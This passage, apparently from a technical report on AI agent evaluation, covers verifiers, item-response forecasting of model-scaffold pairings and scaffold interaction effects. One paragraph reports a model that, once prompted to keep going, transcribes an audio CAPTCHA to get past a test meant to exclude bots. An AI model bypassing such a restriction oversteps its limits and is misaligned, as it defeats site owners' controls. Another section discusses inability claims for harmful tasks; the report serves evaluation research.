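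An evaluator should therefore measure the checker's component scores, *t* and *f*, on answers from the model it will be paired with. Otherwise, a large number of attempts can mislead the evaluator about what the system can do. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that the best number of attempts is often below ten when wrong submissions are penalized.

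### Checkers in later discovery systems

AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, has a nearly ideal checker. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language whose software accepts a proof only if every step is valid. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports that AlphaProof solved 33.2% of past IMO problems, excluding geometry, with two minutes per problem on one of Google's AI chips, 43.7% with 12 hours and 58.3% with 500 chip-days. The longest runs also train the system further on variants of the problem, so they involve more than extra attempts. All of these runs use Lean, so they don't measure what it contributes, but the score would probably have stopped rising much earlier with a less reliable checker.

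At the 2024 olympiad, the same team used a checker to make up for a much weaker source of ideas. Four problems asked contestants to find an answer before proving it. Google's general-purpose model Gemini 1.5 Pro produced hundreds of candidate answers, including the right one for each problem. AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones and went on to prove the right answer for three of the four problems. However, Lean guarantees only that a proof is correct for the formal version of a problem, and experts had translated these problems into Lean by hand.

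AlphaEvolve applies a similar loop to programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the better programs go back to the model as starting points (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an open-source system of this kind with parts of the loop removed. On the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, a simpler loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full one. Both versions kept the evaluator, so the comparison tests how the system uses its scores. Without an evaluator, the system would have had no way to choose between programs.

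A good evaluator helps little if the model can't generate better ideas. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) reports a test in which 100 rounds of AlphaEvolve-style search raised a score only from 0.791 to 0.797. The paper identifies the quality of ideas as the bottleneck, and its own system, which searches the research literature for ideas before writing code, made clearer progress.

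### Letting the model use what it knows

Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician gives Gemini models literature search, code execution, reviewing agents and a shared file system. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) report in *AI co-mathematician* that the system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, entered the problems itself, and the developers did not see them.

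This comparison changes several things at once. The base model ran in Epoch's standard scaffold, with Python and a token limit, while the co-mathematician had its own tools, no token limit and up to 48 hours per problem. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. Both scores appear to predate a June 2026 correction of the benchmark, which *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports found errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers. The 29-point gap is good evidence that the whole system performs better than the base model in a standard scaffold, but it can't show which part was responsible.

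Individual problems from the team's internal tests are more informative about the mechanism. In one, on geometric tilings, the co-mathematician reduced the question to a logic puzzle that a standard solver could handle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think both attempted a purely theoretical solution, which was much harder. They could also run code, but Zheng and colleagues say these models' scaffold made it difficult to develop and test a larger program. If so, the solver removed a bottleneck, and the file system let the model use programming skill it already had. In another problem, on representation theory, literature search supplied the exact statement of a theorem, while the other models had tried to solve the problem without that theorem.

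These are single examples chosen by the developers, and nobody has published a run of the co-mathematician without its file system. The Astra results on ARC-AGI-3 come closest to testing an interface alone, because the model scored far higher at the same effort setting when the scaffold preserved its earlier reasoning.

The co-mathematician revises an argument until its reviewing agents accept it. Zheng and colleagues found that this occasionally produces an argument that is still wrong but whose errors the reviewers can no longer detect. A checker's error rate on first drafts is therefore likely to understate its error rate on drafts revised to satisfy that checker.

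### A screening procedure

Before relying on a low score, an evaluator can look for a tool that would raise it:

1. List the steps of the task, including any that testers usually do by hand. People translated the problems for AlphaGeometry2's main result. When Gemini did the translation, it succeeded on 33 of the 44 that the formal language could express.
2. Test the model on each step separately, supplying correct results for the earlier steps. Repeat each test enough times to distinguish rare success from none, and mark the steps that the model fails.
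3. For each marked step, look for an existing program that does it, a checker that could pick out the model's rare successes, or an interface that would let the model use a skill it has shown elsewhere. Include crude substitutes, such as random guesses passed to a fast engine.
4. Check that the model can state the problem in a form the tool accepts and use what comes back.
5. If every marked step has a candidate, build the combination and test it on the whole task.

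*Newclid* (2024) does part of this for AlphaGeometry. It examines the five problems AlphaGeometry failed and identifies what the engine lacked or why the system could not solve the problem. Wu's method, which already existed, solves two of the five.

If every marked step of a harmful task has a candidate tool, the developer can't use low scores on the parts to claim that the system is unable to do the task until someone has tested the combination. In that case, the developer should publish only the scores and show the list of steps and tools to trusted reviewers, because an attacker could learn from the list what to assemble.

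If a tester finds no candidate for a step, the system may still be able to do the task, because the list describes only one way of doing it. Wu's method, for example, solves some of the hardest geometry problems without adding any points. A tester in 2023 who found that no program was good at inventing extra points might have wrongly concluded that programs couldn't solve any of these problems.

The marks on the list also go out of date, because a new model may no longer need the tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% on FrontierMath's hardest tier, and the co-mathematician built around it scored 48%. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable reached about 90% by summer 2026, apparently on the same tier.

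## Predicting an untested pairing from separate model and scaffold strengths

Nobody can test every model in every scaffold. But if a model has run in some scaffolds, and other models have run in the scaffold of interest, those results may be enough to predict how the untested pair will do. The standard method for this comes from exam design.

### Ability and difficulty

*Item response theory* is a family of statistical models for comparing people who may have answered different questions. The makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, have used it. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, each test-taker has one number for ability and each question has one number for difficulty. The log-odds of a correct answer are the ability minus the difficulty, so

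chance of success = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(ability − difficulty)).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73%, 88% and 95% when ability is one, two and three units higher than difficulty, and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% when ability is lower by the same amounts. These values lie on an S-shaped *logistic curve*, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

Nobody can observe abilities and difficulties directly, so a fitting program estimates them from a table of which systems solved which tasks, choosing values that make the table probable. Only the differences between these values matter, because adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged. An ability of 2 can therefore be interpreted only alongside the other numbers from the same fit.

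### Splitting ability in two

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, apply the method to coding agents. Their test-taker is a model in a scaffold, and they split its ability into two parts:

log-odds of success = model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* places formulas of this type among the "many-facet" Rasch models, which examiners also use to allow for strict and lenient markers.

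In an invented example, model A has an ability of 1.5 and model B 0.5, while scaffold X has an ability of −0.5 and scaffold Y 0.5. Evaluators have tested every pairing except A in Y. On a task of difficulty 1, the predicted log-odds of success for that pairing are 1.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 1, which is a 73% chance.

| Pairing | Easy task (difficulty −1) | Medium task (1) | Hard task (4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
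| B in X | 73% | 27% | 2% | 34% |
| B in Y | 88% | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| A in X | 88% | 50% | 5% | 48% |
| A in Y (predicted) | 95% | 73% | 12% | 60% |

Moving model A from X to Y adds 1 to its log-odds on every task. In percentage points, it adds 7 on the easy task, 23 on the medium one and 7 on the hard one.

The formula has no term for how well a particular model suits a particular scaffold, so switching scaffolds changes the predicted log-odds of success by the same amount for every model. Some real pairings don't fit this pattern. On CORE-Bench, for example, Claude Code raised Opus 4.5's score but lowered Opus 4.1's.

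### Predicting pairings that the fit had not seen

Ge and colleagues collected public task-by-task results for four coding benchmarks. Two, SWE-bench Pro and a code-optimisation benchmark called GSO, used the same scaffold for every model, so only SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0 could be used to test predictions for new pairings. The team divided the agents into five groups, hid one group at a time and fitted the formula to the rest. They then predicted the results of the hidden pairings whose model and scaffold each still appeared in the visible data.

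They scored the predictions by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the method gave a randomly chosen successful run a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failed run. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1.

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + scaffold ability − difficulty | 0.930 | 0.923 |
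| Upper bound: a fit that includes the hidden results | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The additive formula closes 80% of the gap between the baseline and the upper bound on the first benchmark and 88% on the second. Knowing how a model and a scaffold did in other pairings is therefore almost as useful for ranking runs as testing the two together.

### What a high AUC leaves open

The baseline uses no information about the agent, yet it reaches 0.852, so most of the improvement from guessing to 0.930 comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Within a single agent's runs, the additive formula also ranks tasks by difficulty alone, so its advantage over the baseline must come mainly from distinguishing strong agents from weak ones. The comparison doesn't include a version without scaffold ability, so it is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the scaffold and how much from the model.

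AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. Halving every predicted probability would leave the AUC unchanged but halve the predicted benchmark score. An AUC of 0.93 therefore doesn't show that a pairing predicted to solve 60% of tasks will solve about 60%.

Rare successes matter most for an inability claim, but they hardly affect AUC. If 10 of 500 successful runs were on tasks that almost no agent can do, a method that ranked those 10 below every failure would lose at most 0.02 of AUC. The main Terminal-Bench analysis also discards many rare successes before fitting, because it reduces repeated attempts at a task to the majority outcome, so an agent that solves a task once in five attempts counts as a failure.

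The AUC also doesn't show that the two strengths add. Ge and colleagues tried other formulas on SWE-bench Verified, this time hiding individual results instead of whole agents. The sum had an AUC of 0.939, while using only the larger of the two abilities and using only the smaller each gave 0.937. If only the smaller ability counts, a better model doesn't help when the scaffold's ability is the lower one, whereas under the sum it always helps. An evaluator choosing between a new model and a new scaffold needs to know which rule is right, and a difference of 0.002 is little evidence for any of them.

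The data were also a weak test of the additive formula, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds in a fit to all four benchmarks appeared only once. The fitting program can give such a scaffold whatever ability its one pairing requires, so that pairing can't count against the formula. Ge and colleagues observe that scaffolds seen once with a capable model tend to get high ability estimates, which may partly reflect the model's ability.

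### Starting from the forecast and running a few tasks

Ge and colleagues also measured how far the predicted abilities were from the true ones, as part of an experiment in *computerised adaptive testing*. An adaptive test starts with an estimate of ability and picks the task that should be most informative, the one with a predicted chance of success closest to 50%. It updates the estimate after each result and picks again. The team held out 30 pairings on SWE-bench Verified and used the sum of the model and scaffold abilities as each pairing's starting estimate.

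Before any tasks were run, this estimate differed from the pairing's full-benchmark ability by 0.79 on average. A test with randomly chosen tasks and no useful starting estimate needed about ten tasks to get as close. By about 40 tasks the methods had converged, so the starting estimate no longer made much difference.

A miss of 0.79 is large. It means the true chance of success is 31% or 69% on a task where the forecast is 50%, and 0.9% or 4.3% where the forecast is 2%. The error in a whole benchmark's score would usually be smaller than on a task of medium difficulty, because many tasks are so easy or so hard that a change in ability barely affects the result. But 42 of the 72 scaffolds in the four-benchmark fit have abilities between about −0.5 and 0.5, so the average miss is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst of them.

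For an ordinary purchase, it therefore makes sense to use the forecast to choose which pairings to try, then run a few dozen tasks on each. A full run of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500 on average, according to a figure Ge and colleagues cite. Running so few tasks works only where other agents have already attempted them, because choosing which ones to run requires knowing how difficult each task is.

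### New tasks

When no agent has attempted a task, the evaluator also has to estimate its difficulty. Ge and colleagues used language models to do this. In one version, Claude Opus 4.6 read each task with its tests and reference solution and rated features such as how much specialist knowledge the task required. GPT-5.4 explored the code and added its own ratings. A regression then estimated the task's difficulty from the ratings.

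The team fitted everything on three benchmarks and predicted results on the fourth. The AUC was 0.696 when the fourth benchmark was SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 when it was GSO. The baselines, which used only each model's past success rate, scored 0.571 and 0.637, and the upper bounds were about 0.91. Having to estimate task difficulty seems to cause most of the shortfall. The same kind of ratings still gave only 0.743 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.778 for GSO when the tasks were new but the benchmark was already in the data and the agents' abilities were known.

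These forecasts also used a reference solution. An evaluator assessing whether an agent could do a new harmful task may not have one, and on SWE-bench Verified the ratings were clearly less useful when based on the problem statement alone.

### New models

The additive formula can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that isn't in the data. Ge and colleagues left out agents whose model is undisclosed and agents built from several models, where the reliability of a chain of steps is a separate problem. They warn that model and scaffold abilities may stop being independent as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds. A model's results in other people's scaffolds could then understate what it can do in the scaffold it was trained with.

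A new model with no agent results will usually have scores on ordinary question-answering benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, showed how to predict agent performance from such scores. They took the scores of 77 models on eight of these benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted averages that captured as much of the variation between models as possible. The first average accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. They then fitted a logistic curve from these three averages to the models' scores on agent benchmarks. Item response theory uses the same curve, with ability in place of general capability.

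To test the curve, they held out the strongest models and fitted it to the rest, all of which scored at least ten points lower. It predicted the held-out scores accurately, but the test included very few data points, since the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 on another.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, adapted the idea to forecast models that did not yet exist. They used a straight line to predict the best available model's general capability from the date, then a logistic curve to convert that capability into a benchmark score. They measured capability by the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

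They checked six versions of the method on past data, fitting each to older models and predicting newer ones. The version that used Elo ratings had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for predicting scores directly from the date. A version that used a principal component did slightly better, at 8.2, but Elo ratings were easier to get for the newest models. All six benchmarks were question-and-answer tests, and some forecasts reached only two months ahead. The error on agent benchmarks a year ahead could easily be larger.

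For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast the following scores:

| Benchmark | Simple scaffold | Best public scaffolds |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, expert = 1) | 0.73 | no forecast |

For SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold changes the forecast by 33 points, far more than the typical back-test error. The data already contained a similar gap, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solving about 33% of tasks in the team's own scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

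The aggregator's listing quoted earlier allows a rough check of the SWE-bench Verified forecasts. It shows Opus 4.5, which was available by December 2025, at 78% to 79% in three scaffolds. That is about 24 points above the lower forecast and below the higher one, though not by much more than the back-test error. Pimpale and colleagues used a different scaffold, so this doesn't strictly refute the lower forecast. But it fits their warning that the method might be too conservative, because they had fitted it mostly to models from before the shift to long reasoning at inference time.

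### How much general scores reveal

*PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method, intended for models that already exist. It searches about 60,000 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks for the 100 whose results best track an agent benchmark. Song, Sutawika and colleagues tested it with 14 models and four agent benchmarks, leaving out each model in turn and predicting its score from the others. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the method picked the better of two models 84% of the time. It cost roughly a hundredth as much as an agent test with the same accuracy.

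On SWE-bench Verified the error was only 2.1 points, but the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.67, the lowest of the four. This suggests that the error was small partly because most of the 14 models scored close together, in which case guessing the average for every model would also have produced small errors.

The choice of questions is also odd. The method selected 100 questions for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of text-only programming tasks, and 65 of them involved understanding images. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate the strongest models most sharply. So the questions may indicate that a model is generally strong without measuring any skill that the agent uses, and the predictions could be wrong for a model with an unusual mix of strengths. Song and colleagues expect larger errors for models unlike the 14 they used.

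Other studies found that general test scores were poor predictors. *APTBench* (2025) found little correlation between models' scores on popular tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding and their finished versions' scores on agent benchmarks. Most models scored between 80 and 90 on the knowledge and mathematics tests, a range too narrow to explain the differences in their Terminal-Bench scores, which ranged from 15 to over 40.

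Even one agent benchmark may not predict results on another. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that rankings on a telecom customer-service test for agents did not predict rankings on its own office-data tasks. Llama 4 Maverick was usable for some of the office work but scored 18% on the telecom test, about half as much as the much smaller Qwen3 14B.

These results are compatible if general capability mostly separates models of very different strength. Ruan and colleagues' models ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4, so a single average could explain much of the difference between them. Models of similar strength differ in ways that are more specific to the task, and an evaluator choosing between two leading models is usually comparing models of similar strength.

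The same caution applies to claims that the model matters much more than the scaffold. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate models' abilities from question-and-answer tests, then used these estimates to predict success on scientific agent tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the paper's formula explained, and the scaffold for 1.5%. But the study compared three models of very different strength, including GPT-4o from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025, in only two scaffolds, both simple loops. With three similar models and two very different scaffolds, the shares could have been quite different.

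Song and colleagues predict agent scores in only one scaffold, OpenHands. To predict how a new model will do in a different scaffold, an evaluator could use their method to estimate the model's score in OpenHands, convert that score into an ability, and add the difference between the two scaffolds' abilities. Neither paper tests this combination. It would carry the errors of both methods and still assume that the new model responds to the second scaffold as older models did.

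## Testing whether model and scaffold interact

The additive formula assumes a new scaffold changes every model's score by the same amount. An evaluator can test this by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which gives a grid of scores with a row for each model and a column for each scaffold. From each score, the evaluator subtracts the row average and the column average, then adds back the average of the whole grid because the two subtractions removed it twice. The result is the *interaction residual* for that pairing of model and scaffold. A residual of +5 means the pairing scored 5 points higher than the averages for its model and scaffold would suggest. If the formula were exactly right and the scores had no noise, every residual would be zero.

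Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks. One was Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks, from which the team used the 63 that need no specialised graphics chip. The systems solved these numbers of tasks:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 34.00 |
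| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 25.75 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 24.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 10.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
| Average | 20.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 19.9 |

The forecasts, residuals, error estimates and shares of variation below are new calculations from the paper's scores. The paper does not report them.

### Forecasting one cell

Suppose we had to predict how many of the 63 tasks Claude would solve in PI without running it. GPT solved 31 tasks in OpenHands and 38 in PI, so its odds of success rose from 31/32 to 38/25, a factor of 1.57. Claude solved 36 tasks in OpenHands, which gives odds of 36/27. If PI multiplied Claude's odds by the same factor, they would be 1.57 × 36/27 = 2.09, a success rate of 68%, or about 43 tasks. Claude actually solved 19 tasks, or 30%.

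Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds. Adding task counts also gives 43, so the choice of scale does not explain the miss.

Li and colleagues counted one run per task, so part of the 24-task miss may be luck. If a system had the same chance of solving every task, the standard error of the miss would be about 8 tasks. That is an upper limit, because tasks that a system always or never solves add no random variation. The miss is about three times this standard error, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that suggests, because this is the largest miss among the 60 such comparisons in the grid.

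### The whole grid

Differences between the models' averages account for 88% of the variation in tasks solved across all 20 cells, and differences between the scaffolds' averages account for 2%. The remaining 10% combines interaction and noise. (In log-odds, the shares are 89%, 2% and 9%.) By this measure, the additive formula seems to fit very well.

The formula still misranks the top two pairings. GPT in PI solved the most tasks, but the formula ranks it fourth because PI has the lowest average of the four scaffolds. Claude in OpenHands came second, but the formula ranks it seventh. These pairings have the largest residuals in the grid, +6.3 and +9.8 tasks respectively.

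The formula can do well overall and still make these errors because most of the variation is between strong and weak models, as it is with forecasts from general test scores. Without Kimi and DeepSeek, the share of the variation left to interaction and noise rises from 10% to 41%. The 41% figure is the relevant one for an evaluator choosing between leading systems.

By the coin-toss reasoning, luck should account for no more than about half of the original 10%. The other two benchmarks also suggest that the residuals are partly real. TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks done through a terminal, and ALE-CLI has 99 tasks from professional work. The three pairings with the largest residuals on Terminal-Bench 4 had these residuals, in percentage points:

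| Pairing | Terminal-Bench 4 | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in OpenHands | +15.5 | +4.1 | +3.0 |
| GPT in PI | +10.0 | +2.5 | +2.7 |
| Kimi in openJiuwen | +8.5 | +2.1 | +5.8 |

All of these residuals stayed positive on the new tasks, which would be unlikely if they were only noise, but they shrank. A residual from one benchmark therefore predicted the direction of the effect on another much better than the size of the effect. Unequal settings could also produce residuals that persist. For instance, the team raised OpenHands' limits on context and output but left the other packaged scaffolds at their defaults.

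Li and colleagues emphasise that changing the scaffold can reverse the ranking of two models. Claude beat GPT by 5 tasks in OpenHands but lost to it by 19 in PI. The 19-task loss is too large to attribute to chance, but a 5-task lead could easily be chance in single runs. In OpenHands, Claude also led GPT on TUA-Bench but trailed it slightly on ALE-CLI. So there is good evidence that the gap between these models depends on the scaffold, and weaker evidence that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

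### Causes in the run logs

To find out why pairings of model and scaffold differ, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. In the ten closest comparisons, the models met 192 failures they could have acted on and began responding on their own in 180 of them. Diagnosing the problem or writing a targeted fix usually worked. The outcome depended more on whether the scaffold reported the error in a form the model could use than on the model's ability to repair it.

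PI, for example, sets no default time limit on commands. On two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. In one image-editing task in PI, Kimi wrote a script that left the editing program waiting for input, and the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, but the scaffold stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then worked out the cause and completed the task in 11 minutes overall. GPT is less exposed to this problem because it sets its own time limits on more than half of its commands in PI.

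OpenHands ends a run when the model repeats a failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and only one of them scored above zero. In 48 of the 55, Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit request without the text to insert. Kimi did not make this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. PI ends a run if the model's output reaches the length limit, whereas openJiuwen prompts the model to continue. OpenJiuwen resumed 100 runs this way, and 48 of them scored above zero.

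Knowing these causes might allow better forecasts than averages do. If a model rarely sets time limits and a scaffold has none, an evaluator can predict problems before running the two together. Li and colleagues did not test such forecasts, and their explanations are incomplete. They cover Kimi and GPT more fully than Claude, whose fall from 36 tasks to 19 is the largest in the grid. Provider errors also cut off responses in 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench 4. Li and colleagues attribute the failures to PI's poor recovery, but there might be fewer such errors if the experiment were repeated.

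The scaffold can also affect whether a model respects a restriction. In one task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs. In three scaffolds, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Two of these scaffolds, including PI, ended the run there. The third, openJiuwen, automatically sent GPT a message to continue working, and after the second such message GPT transcribed the audio version of the test and passed it. Someone who had tested GPT only in PI would have concluded that it leaves CAPTCHAs to the user.

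### Training a model with its scaffold

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the outputs from successful attempts more likely. If every attempt uses the same scaffold, the model may learn that scaffold's conventions along with the task. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as its reason for training a coding model in several scaffolds. It warns that a model trained in only one scaffold can come to rely on it to decide when to reflect and when to stop.

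*The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested how the training scaffold affected two small open models in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The barest scaffold described each tool in one line. The richest gave full descriptions and, at every step, listed the tools that would work and the object the agent was carrying. With one training method, the larger model scored 22.5 points higher when it was trained and tested in the rich scaffold than when it was trained in the bare one and only tested in the rich one. Retraining in the rich scaffold closed part of a similar gap for the smaller model, which had first been trained in the bare scaffold with a different method. With a fifth of the original training budget, its score rose from 67.6% to 75.9%, still 6.2 points below a copy trained in the rich scaffold from the start.

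Kim and colleagues also renamed the game's 13 tools and merged them into five, without changing what an agent could do. With these new tools, the larger model completed 13.5% of tasks before any training but only 2.7% after training in the bare scaffold, so training had made it worse at using an unfamiliar interface. These are small models in a simple game, and a real scaffold can rarely list which actions will work. But the result matters for claims that a model with published weights can't do something. An outsider can train such a model in a new scaffold, and tests of the original model in that scaffold may understate what the trained pair can do.

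Training a model in several scaffolds does not necessarily even out the differences in its performance between them. In *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on attempts from four coding scaffolds. Its average score in those scaffolds rose by less than one percentage point, and they found no significant gain in a fifth. Averaged over all versions of the model, success ranged from 2.1% in the worst of the four scaffolds to 9.3% in the best. This is a weak test because the training had so little effect in any scaffold.

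Li and colleagues cite larger gains from Polar, a system that trains models through unmodified scaffolds. One model gained 0.6 points in Qwen Code, its developer's scaffold, but 22.6 points in Codex. The model may already have learned Qwen Code's conventions, and so had more to gain from learning Codex's.

If so, one might expect leading models to do best in their own developers' scaffolds, but the results are mixed. Claude scored higher in Claude Code than in any of the four other scaffolds on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Codex ranked second, third and fourth among the five scaffolds tested with GPT on the three benchmarks. An evaluator should therefore include the developer's own scaffold in a test, but cannot assume that the model's score in it is the highest the model can reach.

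### Two larger comparisons

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 workplace tasks, with partial credit for unfinished work. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5 to 10 points for nine of the models, but 39 points for Qwen3.8-27B, which scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose.

The logs show one reason for Qwen's trouble. Goose has no tool for reading text files, so a model has to read them through the command line. The other models did this, but Qwen kept trying to call the missing tool. This happened on only 33 of the 261 tasks the team inspected, too few to account for the whole gap. In other runs, Qwen worked out what to do but never wrote the files.

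One unusual model can distort the residuals of all the others. Qwen's low score lowers Goose's average, which makes every other model look better suited to Goose than it is. When Yao and colleagues removed Qwen, the residual for GLM-5.3-Flash in Goose fell from +4.6 to +1.9 points, although its score had not changed. When the same decomposition is applied to their grid, interaction and noise account for more than a third of the variation with Qwen and about a sixth without it. In the Terminal-Bench grid, dropping the two weakest models raised that share instead. A figure such as "10% interaction" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included.

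In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each task four times, in four scaffolds, on six benchmarks. On 45 of the longer SWE-bench Verified tasks, MiniMax M3 solved 31% in Codex and 63% in OpenCode, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview solved 36% and 32%. The gap between the models changed by 36 points, about five times the standard error under the coin-toss assumption. Here too, the evidence for an interaction is stronger than the evidence that the models' ranking reverses, because DeepSeek's lead in Codex is only slightly larger than its standard error.

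The paper calculates residuals for a different quantity, the *valid completion rate*, which is the share of runs that end normally and leave a result the grader can assess, whether or not it is correct. Kimi K2.7 in Codex had an average residual of almost zero across the six benchmarks, even though it was 17.6 points below expectation on the software tasks and 14.4 points above on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning over long contexts.

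A model can also complete more runs validly in one scaffold than in another and still score much lower. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days, Kimi completed every run validly in Codex but scored 12 out of 100. In a scaffold called DeepAgents, it completed only 53% of runs validly but scored 59. A residual in the valid-completion rate can help locate a fault, but it doesn't show which pairing is more capable.

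### Weaker models and the choice of scaffold

These studies disagree, as the earlier scaffold comparisons did, about whether weaker models depend more on the scaffold. Yao and colleagues found that models with lower average scores varied more between scaffolds, with a rank correlation of −0.76 (−0.67 without Qwen). The pattern disappeared when they counted only tasks completed in full (+0.16). In *When Agents Fail*, the usually weakest model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, varied least across scaffolds. When each model's results on valid runs were expressed as a percentage of its best result, Qwen's range was 20 points, compared with 26 and 27 for the other two models.

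Whether model and scaffold appear to interact can also depend on the scale. On Terminal-Bench 4, changing the scaffold moved DeepSeek's score by up to 4 tasks and Claude's by up to 17, but the ranges are nearly equal in log-odds, at 1.2 and 1.1. DeepSeek's range is very uncertain because it rests on the difference between solving two tasks and solving six. In Kim and colleagues' game, the strongest untrained model, GPT-5 Mini, gained the most from a richer scaffold.

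Someone buying a system may lose little by ignoring the interaction between model and scaffold. Yao and colleagues compared using one scaffold for all models with choosing one for each model, and tested both approaches on held-out tasks. Choosing separately raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points but barely changed the average score. In *When Agents Fail*, OpenCode was selected every time when each model's scaffold was chosen using the other two models' results. It was the best scaffold for two of the three models and a close second for the other.

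Interaction matters more for an inability claim, because the claim depends on the highest score that any pairing can reach. On Terminal-Bench 4, the two highest scores came from the two pairings with the largest positive residuals. Luck may have contributed to both, since the top scores in a grid of single runs are more likely to be lucky than unlucky. Even so, the additive formula predicted a top score of about 36 tasks among the 20 systems and wrongly identified GPT in openJiuwen as the best. It also predicted that Claude would solve 26 tasks in OpenHands, where it solved 36.

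## Predicting multi-step and multi-agent systems from the reliability of their parts

An evaluator who knows how often an agent succeeds at each step of a multi-step task can try to calculate how often it completes the whole task. Engineers do this for machines with the *series rule*. If a system works only when every part works, and the parts fail independently, the system's reliability is the product of the parts' reliabilities. By this rule, an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

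### Noticing and repairing failures

The series rule assumes that one failed step ruins the task, but an agent may notice the failure and try again. Let *p* be the chance that a step succeeds and *d* the share of failures that the agent notices. If it retries each noticed failure once, and the retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, the step's success rate becomes

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *p*.

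With *p* at 95% and *d* at 80%, each step succeeds 98.8% of the time, and the 20-step task succeeds 79% of the time instead of 36%.

| Step success | No failures noticed | Half noticed | 80% noticed | All noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 32% | 57% | 82% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 79% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 96% | 99.8% |

An agent whose steps succeed 90% of the time and that notices most of its failures therefore completes more tasks than one whose steps succeed 95% of the time but that notices none. Without any error detection, the 95% agent would have to cut its failure rate per step from 5% to 1.2% to complete the same 79% of tasks. Benchmarks seldom score error detection separately. An evaluator could measure it by planting errors at known steps and counting how many the agent finds. The result will also depend on the scaffold. In the run logs that Li and colleagues studied,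 Kimi fixed its hanging script only where the scaffold reported a timeout.

Retries help less if the step failed because it was too hard for the model. If only half the retries succeed, the success rate for the whole task in the example falls from 79% to 54%.

### Errors that cause more errors

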